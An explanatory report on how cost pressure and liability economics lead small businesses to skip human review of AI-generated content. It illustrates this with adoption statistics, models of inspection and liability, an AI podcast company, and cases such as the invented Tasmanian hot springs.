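# How cost pressure removes human review from generative AI work, and what can restore it

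## What is human review of AI output, and how does it disappear?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, and can correct or stop it, before it takes effect. A blog post takes effect when the public can read it, a court filing when the lawyer submits it, and a chatbot's answer when the customer sees it. Many businesses call the reviewer the "human in the loop". Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an article that grew out of a panel discussion with people from industry, give this person both the responsibility for reviewing the output and the authority to overturn it. Review in this sense excludes an employee who reads a draft but can't hold it back, and a manager who could hold it back but never reads it.

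Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) has changed when people check work for mistakes. A business that wanted a web page used to need somebody to write it, and the writer was the first person who could notice a mistake. Now AI can produce a finished, formatted page before anyone has read any of it.

The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a business or person that uses the system in its own work, such as a tour company that has ChatGPT draft its blog or a marketing agency that uses ChatGPT to write posts for clients. Tate and Yang write that people most often hold the organisation using the tool responsible for its output, though the provider may share the blame if the tool is faulty.

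### From prompt to publication

In an invented example, a family tour company has an owner, a part-time office assistant and two guides. It wants a blog post about five quiet beaches within an hour's drive, because such posts bring people from search engines to its booking page.

The assistant types a prompt giving the topic, length and tone. The assistant can also paste in the guides' notes on the beaches, or let the AI system supply the facts. Pasting in the notes prevents some errors, but it is not review, because there is no output to check yet.

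A few seconds later the draft arrives, with driving times, parking advice and a line saying that the third beach has a lifeguard in summer. Suppose everything is right except the lifeguard. The assistant could catch the error, but only by knowing the beach or looking it up, not by reading for spelling and tone. If the draft then goes to a guide who takes customers to that beach every week, the guide will probably spot the mistake in a minute. Finally, the person who publishes the page can still ask whether anyone has confirmed the details. After that, a customer may complain and the owner may fix the page, but a family may already have gone swimming there, expecting a lifeguard.

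A checkpoint is a fixed point in a workflow where human review should happen. The tour company has one if it requires a guide to read every post before it goes live. Without that rule, somebody might catch the error at several points, but nobody has to check for it. Website software can enforce the rule by holding each post as a draft until a second person approves it, but it can usually also publish posts on a schedule with nobody present.

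Firms interviewed in spring 2025 for *AI Adoption Research*, a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described much the same routine. One very small business said it generated blogs with ChatGPT and relied on whoever generated them to know the subject well enough to proofread. Only a few of the firms interviewed had a specific procedure for checking, usually a checklist. Mostly, the person who had used the AI checked its output.

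### Forms of review

The tour company's guide reads every item. This is the most thorough arrangement and the one most people imagine when they hear "human review". The work grows in proportion to the output, so the cost of review starts to matter as output increases.

A business that produces a lot of text may check a sample instead. If one post in twenty contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads ten random posts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one bad post, assuming they recognise the error. Sampling over a long period gives the owner a fair idea of how often the system goes wrong, but little protection against any single bad post, because everything outside the sample goes out without review.

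Customer-service chatbots tend to work by escalation, answering ordinary questions and passing the rest to a person. The rule for passing a question on might cover any message containing the word "refund", or any customer who asks for a human. The person reviews only what the rule selects, so a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking question reaches the customer without review.

In a sign-off, a named person approves the finished work and takes responsibility for it. The signature looks the same whether that person checked every line carefully or checked nothing. Review is nominal when the checkpoint exists on paper but nobody has the time, skill or power to catch errors. Any form of review can become nominal, but sign-off does so most easily because approving takes one click.

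### Why the errors are hard to see

A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a lifeguard who does not exist. Language models, the systems behind tools like ChatGPT, generate text a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. The resulting text is true often enough to make the tools useful. But when a model lacks a fact, it can still produce a well-formed false sentence in the same assured tone as a true one.

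Human drafts tend to show their weak points more clearly than AI drafts do. A writer who is unsure leaves a gap, hedges, or writes "check this" in the margin, and an experienced editor slows down at those places. Readers also take precision as a sign that somebody looked something up, but a driving time of 47 minutes in AI text may have no source. Tate and Yang call such material, which seems professional but is of uncertain quality, "workslop."

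A reviewer has to compare the text with something outside it, such as a map, a phone call or a guide's memory. The reviewer also needs this comparison to catch omissions, because a draft that leaves out the tide times can strand somebody even if everything in it is true.

Not everyone who reports reviewing AI text does this. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, examined more than 8,500 written answers that American firms gave in autumn 2024. Many respondents said they still needed a writer to review AI copy, but the paper's example is about putting the copy into the firm's own voice. A writer can do that well and still leave the lifeguard in. Another respondent, who used AI to look things up, did insist on confirming the answers because they were so often wrong.

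### Small firms and how many of them use AI

In this report, a small operator is a deployer with few staff and little money, such as a sole practitioner, a local newspaper or a family tour company. No official category matches this exactly, because statisticians sort firms by headcount and not by how much money they have. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which Ipsos carried out for DSIT, divides firms into sole traders, micro businesses (up to 9 employees), small businesses (10 to 49), medium businesses (50 to 249) and large businesses (250 or more). Most small operators fall into the first two groups. American figures need more care, because the survey that Sanchez-Moyano and her colleagues used counts any firm with fewer than 500 employees as small.

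Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of AI users among firms with four or fewer employees below 20% in data running to early May, and found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20. Later rounds were higher. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the blogger Simon Willison averaged the six rounds up to early October and got 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, compared with 40.7% for those with 250 or more. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

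British figures are higher. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. The *UK Business Data Survey*, conducted from October 2025 to January 2026, found that 40% of sole traders, 41% of micro businesses and 82% of large businesses used AI. Its figures are probably higher partly because it excluded firms that handle no digital data, and because its definition of AI named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and included free tools. For the European Union, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports a Eurostat figure of about 20% in 2025, which covers only firms with at least ten employees and so leaves out most small operators.

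Somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of very small firms say they use AI. Actual use may well be higher. The ONS found that 55% of British workers reported using AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. An owner who does not know that an employee drafts with AI cannot put a human check in the right place.

Much of what small firms make with AI is text and images for the public. In DSIT's study, 81% of micro businesses that used AI or planned to had creative work and content in mind, as did 91% of such hotels and caterers of all sizes. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, of 2,474 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 64% used AI for written marketing content and 73% spent $100 a month or less on AI. Those owners are not typical of small firms, but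 their spending gives an idea of scale. Only 4% of sole traders and micro businesses in the *UK Business Data Survey* had a customer-service chatbot, against 21% of large businesses. Somebody could therefore have read most of small firms' AI output before it went out.

### Five ways review goes missing

Most firms say they check AI output. Among the 700 AI-using businesses in DSIT's study, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. At least some was reported by 87% of both micro and large businesses, compared with 77% of mid-sized firms, which suggests that small firms don't simply neglect review. But the figures are self-reported, date from spring 2025 and exclude firms with fewer than five employees. The question also combined input with checking, so a firm that rewrites AI copy for style but never checks a fact could honestly answer "significant".

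Review can be missing because nobody ever set it up. For example, a campsite owner might link a writing tool to the campsite's blog and set it to post every Monday, without ever adding a check. The firms that told DSIT's interviewers they had no oversight were mostly new to AI or used it rarely, and they saw no need to check what ChatGPT gave them. In the *UK Business Data Survey*, 3% of AI-using sole traders and 8% of micro businesses had a formal AI policy, against 56% of large businesses. A missing policy is weak evidence of missing review, though, because a sole trader who reads every post before it goes up has no reason to write the rule down.

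A business can also remove an existing human check. *A local newspaper makes its only sub-editor redundant and goes on running AI-written match reports.* Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who wanted to use AI to shrink the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. AI-related job cuts are not yet common in Britain. The ONS found that around half of businesses in every size band saw no effect of AI on headcount. Reductions were most frequent among medium-sized firms, where just under 7% reported one. A very small firm can lose a check without losing staff, for example when the owner stops reading through the newsletter on Sunday evenings.

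Thinning is harder to notice because the checkpoint remains. *A letting agent who once read ten AI-drafted property descriptions a week now gets eighty, and approves them after reading only the subject line.* The agent can still truthfully say that a person approves everything. According to Tate and Yang, someone with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert needs hours to check it. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the total work has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. Some reviewers let things through because they cannot keep up. Others may leave, and the junior staff who replace them may trust the output more and approve it faster. Tate and Yang's account is based on conversations, not measurements, and describes organisations large enough to have separate writers and reviewers. In a firm of three, one person often does both jobs,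 so thinning is easy to mistake for ordinary haste.

Sometimes each side of a contract believes that the other is checking. *A hotel buys a monthly package of blog posts from an agency. The hotel assumes that the agency verifies them, and the agency assumes that the hotel will, since the hotel knows the area.* Arrangements that allow this misunderstanding are common. In the *UK Business Data Survey*, 23% of sole traders and 26% of micro businesses with a website left its management entirely to an outside developer or platform, compared with 12% of large businesses. The figures don't show who reads the text, but that question arises in every such arrangement. An owner may also assume that the AI provider has ensured accuracy, but the provider's general tests of its system don't check whether a particular post about a local beach is correct.

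Finally, review can lapse when the only person who does it is away. *The owner of a walking-tour business normally reads every post before it goes out, but the scheduling software keeps publishing while they are on a two-week trek without a signal.* Something similar happened at an Australian tour company. Its owner normally reviewed each post from an outside marketing firm but was abroad when a faulty AI-generated one appeared (RNZ, 2026). A larger business can name a deputy, and a business with a single reviewer can get much the same protection by setting the software to hold every post until that person returns.

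## When does skipping review pay?

The walking-tour business can hold its posts until the owner comes back and lose two weeks of blog traffic, or publish them unreviewed and risk publishing a mistake. Factories face a similar choice with parts from suppliers, because inspecting every part costs money and so does building a faulty one into a product. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, gave a rule for that choice in his book *Out of the Crisis*.

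### Deming's all-or-none rule

The rule described in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) uses three numbers: the average share of defective parts (p), the cost of inspecting one part (k₁), and the cost of repairing the finished product when a defective part gets in (k₂). Skipping an inspection saves k₁ but adds an average of p × k₂ in repairs. The factory therefore spends least by inspecting every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and by inspecting none if p is smaller. Inspecting half of them is never cheapest, because if one inspection saves money on average, so does the next.

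In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one. Testing would have saved money if more than 1 circuit in 100 was faulty. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, yet the company tested them all and wasted almost $18 for every 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. Its break-even point was 1 mistake in 2,000 transactions, and the actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so it should have checked every transaction.

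The rule assumes that the factory has a single kind of part to consider and spares to replace the bad ones. It also assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, and that the product fails this test if and only if the part is defective. Finally, the defect rate has to be stable, so a factory that chooses "no inspection" still has to inspect now and then to know that the rate hasn't changed.

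Most of these assumptions don't hold for AI text. Nobody runs a final test on a blog post, so a false statement about a lifeguard reaches the public and may never lead to a complaint. The error rate can jump when the provider changes the model, or when the assistant asks about a beach that few people have written about. Most importantly, a tour company may pay nothing if an error harms a swimmer, whereas Deming's factory pays for its own repairs.

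### Counting only what the operator pays

To adapt the rule, let p be the chance that an AI output contains a serious error, H the harm such an error does, and d the probability that a reviewer catches it. A check then prevents p × d × H of harm on average. If the check costs c, it is worth doing when p × d × H is greater than c, counting everyone's gains and losses.

The operator saves less than that. The victim may not notice the error, or may decide that suing isn't worth the trouble, so the operator has to pay only with some probability q. And nobody can collect more than A, the operator's reachable assets. Review therefore pays the operator when

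p × d × q × min(H, A) > c

where min(H, A) means the smaller of the two. The left side is the private loss that the check avoids, private loss being the part of the harm that the deployer itself ends up paying for.

In this invented example, a lawyer who works alone has an AI-drafted court filing with 20 citations. Checking them takes two hours at $250 an hour, so c is $500. The filing has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and a careful check catches it 90% of the time. The harm is $10,000, and the lawyer has to pay in half of cases. Real courts can impose very different penalties and can also discipline the lawyer. The table varies the lawyer's assets and the error rate.

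| Situation | Harm the check prevents | What it saves the lawyer | Lawyer's cheapest choice | Best choice counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% error rate, assets above $10,000 | $1,800 | $900 | Check | Check |
| 20% error rate, only $3,000 collectable | $1,800 | $270 | Skip | Check |
| 5% error rate, assets above $10,000 | $450 | $225 | Skip | Skip |

In the last row, the lawyer is right to skip the check, even though some clients will suffer from errors it would have caught. Two hours of a lawyer's time are worth more than the $450 of harm the check would prevent.

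The middle row is the troubling one, and it covers a wide range of error rates. Counting the costs to everyone, the check is worth doing once the error rate passes 5.6%. It pays for the lawyer with ample assets only above 11.1%, and for the lawyer with $3,000 only above 37%. Even if an AI tool put a serious error in a third of filings, the poorer lawyer would still save money by skipping the check.

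The table compares a full check with none, but a lawyer could also just confirm that each cited case exists. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models chains of AI systems that pass work to each other, compares each level of checking with the level below it. A more thorough check pays only if its extra cost is no greater than the extra loss it avoids. Suppose the quick check takes 20 minutes, costs $83 and catches 60% of serious errors. It would save the lawyer with $3,000 about $180, so even this lawyer should do it. The full check would cost another $417 but save the richer lawyer only another $300, so both lawyers would stop at the quick check. The extra hour and 40 minutes would still be worth spending overall, because it would prevent $600 of harm across everyone affected.

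In the same model, a check removes only errors from an earlier step, so even a perfect check has limited value if most errors arise afterwards. A lawyer who checks the citations and then asks the AI system to shorten the filing may need to check them again.

### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages or fines that a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that somebody with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because the victim bears the other $70,000.

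In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses a level of care, measured by its cost x, and the probability of an accident p(x) falls as care rises. The best level of care minimises x + p(x) × L, where L is the loss an accident would cause. An injurer with no aversion to risk and assets y below L can lose only y, and so takes less care. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, those with sufficiently low assets take no care. Above that level of assets, care rises with assets.

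The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they failed to take proper care. Taking care then removes all liability, as well as making an accident less likely. In the citation example, a lawyer who checks under strict liability still has to pay for the 10% of errors that the check misses. Under negligence, the lawyer would owe nothing for those errors if the check met the legal standard. For a lawyer with $5,200 of reachable assets, the $500 check would save $468 under strict liability and $520 under negligence, so it would be worth the cost only under negligence. With $3,000, the check would cost more than it saves under either rule.

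Shavell assumed for simplicity that care costs effort, not money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, the ranking reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence. Money spent on care is also no longer there for a victim to collect. In the lawyer's case this changes the sums by about $5, which is too little to reverse the ranking. Still, negligence doesn't always produce more care, and it may matter whether an owner checks the work in the evening or pays a freelance editor.

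Voluntary insurance may not solve this problem. Shavell showed that people with few assets may rationally buy none, even if they dislike risk. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes to insuring the $70,000 they would never have paid anyway. Compulsory insurance would fix this, and it would also lead to proper care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and price accordingly. If they can't, an insured firm may take even less care than before, because its own assets are no longer at stake.

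Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets to carry on the activity. This excludes firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) lists the exclusion of low-asset parties as a drawback of both asset and insurance requirements. The 1986 article also discusses extending liability to richer parties who can control the injurer, regulating safety directly, and imposing criminal penalties, and describes each as imperfect.

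Having few assets (being "judgment-proof") is a different problem from being hard to catch (being a "disappearing defendant"). Economists long used the two terms as synonyms, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes separating them. In the formula, the first problem is a low A and the second is a low q. Bigger awards can offset a low q but not a low A. If courts doubled the award to $20,000, a lawyer with plenty of assets would have twice as much reason to check, but nothing would change for a lawyer with $3,000. Making it easier for victims to discover errors and bring claims would affect both lawyers. But even if the poorer one had to pay every time, the check would save only $540.

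Having few assets can also lead people to take on more risky work than they otherwise would. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a publisher with little to lose might put out far more material than it would if it had to pay for all its mistakes.

### Fewer errors per item, more errors in total

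AI systems make fewer mistakes than they used to, but they also make it cheap to produce much more, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If a tour company goes from publishing 100 posts a year with serious errors in 8% of them to 1,000 posts with serious errors in 2%, the number of bad posts rises from 8 to 20.

The falling error rate can also lead the company to stop reviewing posts. Suppose that checking a post costs $10 and catches 90% of serious errors, and that each error does $1,000 of harm, of which the company pays $200 on average. At an 8% error rate, a check prevents an average of $14.40 in losses to the company, more than it costs, so the company checks every post and fewer than one bad post a year gets through. At 2%, a check prevents only $3.60 in losses, so the company stops checking. Every decision along the way has saved the company money, but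 all 20 bad posts now reach the public, about 25 times as many as before.

In this example, the company should have kept checking, because reviewing all 1,000 posts would cost $10,000 and prevent $18,000 of harm. If each error did only $500 of harm, review would prevent $9,000 of harm and no longer be worth its cost, even though there would still be 20 bad posts a year. The $10,000 figure is also based on every check costing the same. If the guides who know the beaches are already working full weeks, later checks will cost more.

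### Why checking stays expensive

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verification depends on human time. In their model, the cost of verification equals the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was right, divided by the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was a mistake.

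They give each task a verification budget, the most a firm is willing to pay for safety. The left side of the formula above plays much the same role. When automation is cheap and verification costs more than the budget, using the output unverified is in the firm's own interest. Liability and insurance can raise the budget, and better monitoring tools can lower the cost of verification.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People learn to spot errors by doing routine work, and firms are handing that work to AI. A junior lawyer who has never looked up 500 citations by hand will probably be slower to notice an odd one. The argument is theoretical, and it would fail if tools for checking improved as quickly as tools for writing. They also assumed their formula for verification costs and did not estimate it from data on actual reviewers.

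The person who decides whether to check AI output is often an employee, who spends the effort while the firm bears most of the loss from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, a small difference in ability can switch a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it unchecked. Better AI can leave the firm worse off, because it gives workers who are poor at checking a reason to stop doing the work themselves. The workers choose by weighing their own effort against their own share of the loss, and they are neither lazy nor mistaken about how good the AI is.

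Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI system alone matched them in 36.8%, and the clinician using it matched them in 39.5%, taking about a third less time than when working alone. A hospital that measured only time would miss the drop in accuracy. The example shows how to fit the model to real data but doesn't test its predictions, and 38 cases from one person are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

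So far, the formula also omits customers who leave without suing. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) studies businesses that buy answers from AI models and resell them to customers who can't see how carefully anyone has checked them. A customer who gets a hallucination stops buying from the seller. The seller does no checking if future business is worth nothing to it, but does check if that business is worth enough. It checks more when more of its customers have a lot to lose from errors.

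By this reasoning, an accountant with monthly clients has more reason to check than a company selling airport transfers to tourists who visit once. In the model, customers notice every hallucination, which often overstates the risk of losing them. New customers in the model have heard nothing about earlier customers' experiences, which leaves out online reviews and understates the risk.

Lost business can be added to the formula as R, the future profit that an error would cost the operator:

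p × d × (q × min(H, A) + R) > c

The assets a firm has today don't limit R. For the lawyer with $3,000, the full check would again be better than no check if an error would also drive away clients worth at least about $1,280 in profit. A firm with little money but loyal customers may therefore have good reason to check.

Throwing a draft away can also be better than checking it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, trust it or pay to verify it, and finds that above a certain cost, verifying is never strictly the best choice. The same arithmetic applies to a business with a draft that is worth $300 if it is right and costs $700 if it is wrong. If a perfect check costs $70, checking beats discarding the draft when it has more than a 23% chance of being right, and beats trusting it when that chance is below 90%. Once the check costs $210, checking is not strictly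 the best choice at any probability, so the business should either use the draft unchecked or discard it.

### A podcast for a dollar

Inception Point AI, a podcast company with eight staff, is one of the few businesses that publish what their AI output costs. Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (September 2025) reported that each episode cost $1, took about an hour to generate and made a profit if 20 people listened. The figures came from The Hollywood Reporter, which said the profit was before overhead, according to the text quoted in Isegoria's *The company is able to produce each episode for $1 or less*.

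The chief executive, Jeanine Wright, said in Podcast Business Journal's interview *Jeanine Wright*, "There's no way we're listening to the overwhelming majority of our content". But staff listened to new shows about politics and news before release, and Wright wanted a person to review health advice too. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, the company otherwise chose topics the AI models were unlikely to get wrong, so that people didn't have to review every episode, and had several language models cross-check the content. In effect, it sorted episodes by risk and had people review either all or none of each group.

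The 19 episodes that a reporter listened to for Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* ran 202 minutes in all, or nearly 11 minutes each on average. At that length, listening once to a week's output would take about 530 hours, the full-time work of 13 people. Paying them $20 an hour would add about $3.50 to the cost of a $1 episode and raise the number of listeners needed to break even from 20 to about 90.

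Episodes earned too little to justify the cost of listening to them. If 20 listeners cover a dollar of costs, each brings in about 5 cents. TheWrap reports 12 million downloads across at least 175,000 episodes, or about 69 downloads and $3.40 per episode. Even if an error wiped out an episode's entire revenue, the average loss would be less than the cost of listening to it.

Errors got through that anyone listening would have caught at once. Indicator's reporter heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences. *Inception Point AI Silent Freeze Signals Trouble for Synthetic Podcast Networks* describes other episodes in which synthetic voices read out the developers' instructions, or asked for clarification in English in the middle of a Spanish biography.

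A calculation for one episode also leaves out damage to the rest of the catalogue. The same article links the lack of oversight to new filters at directories such as the Podcast Index, which remove low-effort AI shows from recommendation charts. A groan in a show about whales may cost that episode a few cents, but enough lapses like it can lead a directory to stop recommending the whole network.

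The company stopped publishing most of its shows in May 2026, and its executives blamed a move to a new platform. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reported that by September the company had 300 active shows and was no longer trying to make money from them. Wright said that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but denied that the catalogue itself was a stunt. The one-dollar cost of an episode explains why nobody listened before release, but it is poor evidence that skipping review made the business profitable. There is also no good evidence that the errors caused the business to fail. The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and says that it transforms existing content instead of generating shows from scratch.

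## What happened when event organisers and tour sellers published unchecked AI material?

A listener can switch off a bad podcast episode after a minute, but people who read about an event or a tourist attraction may buy tickets or drive for hours before they find out that something is wrong. Small firms published AI material about events or attractions in Glasgow in 2024, Tasmania in 2025 and Cornwall in 2026. Press coverage emphasised the AI in all three cases, but only the Tasmanian case began with a false statement that nobody had noticed.

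### Willy's Chocolate Experience

In February 2024 a London company called House of Illuminati put on a family event in Glasgow, loosely based on Roald Dahl's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Tickets cost £35. Salon (2024) describes AI-generated advertising pictures and a website that offered a garden of giant sweets, an "Imagination Lab" and a twilight tunnel. A visit was supposed to last 45 minutes to an hour.

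Families found a nearly empty warehouse with a small bouncy castle, a few backdrops and some cheap decorations. Some said it took five minutes to walk through. The actors had instructions to give each child one jelly bean and a quarter of a cup of lemonade. Children cried, several parents called the police, and the company closed the event partway through its opening day, before some ticket holders had got in.

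AI apparently wrote the script as well. Paul Connell, a comedian, was offered the part of Willy Wonka by phone on a Thursday, and the dress rehearsal was the next day. He received 15 pages of what he called "AI-generated gibberish" and, according to Gizmodo (2024), had one day to learn them. The script introduced a villain called the Unknown, an evil chocolate maker who lives in the walls, and the performer playing the role terrified children by coming out from behind a mirror. Wonka was then meant to suck up the Unknown with a vacuum cleaner. When Connell asked whether there was one, the organisers said they hadn't got that far and told him to improvise. The evidence that AI wrote the script is Connell's description, and neither Salon nor Gizmodo names a tool.

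Connell read the script before the public heard it and could see that it was bad, but he had joined days before the opening and had no authority over it. He could only perform it, change it as he went along or walk out. The people running House of Illuminati could have withdrawn it, but they either didn't read it or read it and went ahead. The missing vacuum cleaner suggests that nobody had compared the script with a list of props.

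The company's director, Billy Coull, apologised on television and blamed holographic paper that had not arrived in time. A late delivery could explain a missing visual effect, though not the single jelly bean. If his account is right, the company had planned something closer to the pictures.

House of Illuminati promised a full refund to every ticket buyer in a social media post that it later deleted. At the start of March, attendees said they were still waiting. It is unclear whether they ever got their money back, or whether any authority took action against the company. Four tickets for the five-minute walk cost £140, which is probably too little for a family to sue over. Kirsty Paterson, who played an Oompa Loompa, told the Daily Mail that she had not been paid, and another actor, Michael Archibald, doubted that any of the performers would be.

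Customers paid in advance, so their refunds depended on the company still having the money. An organiser who has already spent the ticket income on a venue and props can promise everyone a refund but be unable to pay it. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it can arise even when each customer's claim is only £35.

### Weldborough Hot Springs

Australian Tours and Cruises, owned by a married couple who employ sales staff, runs the Tasmania Tours website. It published a faulty article there while an owner was abroad. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the article recommended Weldborough Hot Springs as a "tranquil haven" in the forests of north-east Tasmania and a favourite among hikers. Weldborough is a real town, but it has no hot springs.

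The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the AI tool and the marketing contractor as unknown. It also quotes the article's headline, "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", which may explain what went wrong. A language model asked for seven hot springs will tend to produce seven, even if it has to make some up. The prompt is not public, so this is a guess.

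The owner, Scott Hennessey, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the company was trying to "compete with the big boys" and had to keep refreshing its content. In The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination*, he adds that the firm lacked the "horsepower" to write enough itself, so it outsourced part of the work. He also said the AI content was sometimes "perfect" and sometimes completely wrong. He therefore knew the posts needed checking, and he normally checked them himself, so review still depended on him.

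Hennessey's trip explains how the article was published, but not why it stayed online. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 2025. Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, began getting questions about the springs in September, and the ABC reported the story in January 2026. Even if the July date is wrong, people had been asking about the springs for around four months before the ABC's report. Unless Hennessey was away that whole time, he could have come back and checked the posts he had missed.

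Hennessey might still have missed the error. The company is in New South Wales, and Weldborough had 33 residents at the 2021 census. A reader who doesn't know the area has no reason to doubt a hot spring in a forest. To catch the mistake, he would have had to look the place up or ask a local such as Probert, who could have told him in under a minute.

Instead she told the tourists one at a time. Calls started slowly but rose to about five a day, and two or three people a day came to the hotel looking for the springs. If that lasted three months and each call took two minutes, the calls would have taken up 15 hours of the hotel's time. Between 180 and 270 people would have come in person, which fits The New Daily's report of "hundreds of tourists". Anyone who made a special trip from Launceston drove about 220 kilometres there and back and found a river so cold that people wear wetsuits to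 search it for sapphires and tin.

The tour company had little reason to expect a claim from Probert, who had no contract with it, or from people who had only read a free article on its website and had bought nothing from it. It may not have heard about the mistake for months, because the people who discovered it asked at the hotel. In the earlier formula, q (the chance that the operator has to pay) was close to zero. Most of the company's own loss came from R, the future business that an error drives away, and it came all at once when the press picked up the story. The company told CNN that the online hate and the damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying". The number of bookings it lost is unknown.

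Probert offered free beer to anyone who could find the springs, and said sympathetically that small businesses struggle to keep everything up to date. A similar mistake about a hiking trail could get someone killed. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University, told CNN that she had often seen AI get the length, difficulty or weather of a day walk wrong, and that some of Tasmania's remote walks have no services or phone coverage.

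Hardy also said that, according to tourism research, 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. Because an itinerary includes many details, the error rate per detail could be much lower. If an itinerary contains 30 separate facts and each fact has a 7 or 8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 90% of such itineraries will have at least one error. The figure is also a poor guide to how often a blog post invents an entire attraction. But it does suggest that a reviewer who confirms only that each place exists will miss many smaller mistakes.

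### Kernow Christmas Market

The most recent case is the Kernow Christmas Market, which opened in a warehouse in Redruth, Cornwall, in November 2026. LADbible's *The Willy Wonka experience has happened all over again* (2026) contrasts the advertising pictures of wreaths, banners, lights and Christmas trees with visitors' photographs of a sparsely decorated space and a handful of traders. High winds had also closed the funfair planned alongside the market. *Why did the Kernow Christmas Market get canceled?* (Miraflor, 2026) describes photographs circulating online that showed buckets on the floor, reportedly to catch water from a leak.

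David Rowland of Rowlands Attractions created the images with AI, and afterwards called the criticism a "lesson learned". His company was involved in running the event, so this was not a case of organisers forgetting to check an outside contractor's work.

It is less clear who else could have compared the pictures with the building. LADbible names Pool Market as the organiser. But in a statement LADbible carried, the Christmas market's organisers wrote that they had meant to work alongside Pool Market and bring it more visitors, and that they did not control parts of the venue. Rowlands Attractions later told traders to book directly with Pool Market. Most likely, Pool Market provided the space and Rowlands Attractions ran the Christmas event inside it. If so, the people who knew the warehouse best may have had no say in how it was advertised.

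The statement, which LADbible reported on 23 November, acknowledged that traders felt they hadn't received quite what the organisers had promised, and said that improvements would follow. By 26 November the organisers had cancelled all the traders' bookings, promised refunds and taken down the market's Facebook page. It is not yet clear whether the traders have received their money.

The traders lost their booking fees and also sales, which a refund would not cover. Only a few weekends were left before Christmas, and by the time the market closed, other markets may have had no room for them. Visitors had wasted a journey, and a national news story described Pool Market as the organiser of an event that it may only have hosted.

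### A mistake, an exaggeration or a lie

The tour company made an honest mistake when it published an article about hot springs that did not exist. It gained nothing from sending people there and would presumably have deleted the article if it had known. A reviewer is useful in this situation because the business wants to hear about the error.

In Glasgow and Cornwall, the organisers advertised something more lavish than they delivered. They could see the warehouse for themselves and didn't need a reviewer to describe it. The Glasgow script is a partial exception. Someone with the authority to rewrite it could have removed the Unknown, a character that upset children, but the warehouse would still have been bare.

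Advertising for a future event is also hard to check, because there is nothing yet to compare the picture with. A drawing of a hall full of Christmas trees may fairly show the plan in September but be badly misleading by November. Somebody has to compare the picture with what the organiser has ordered and paid for, and do so again as opening day approaches. If the trees aren't coming, the organiser can replace the picture and warn people who have already booked. But that means losing sales and perhaps paying refunds, and an employee who spots the problem usually can't make that decision.

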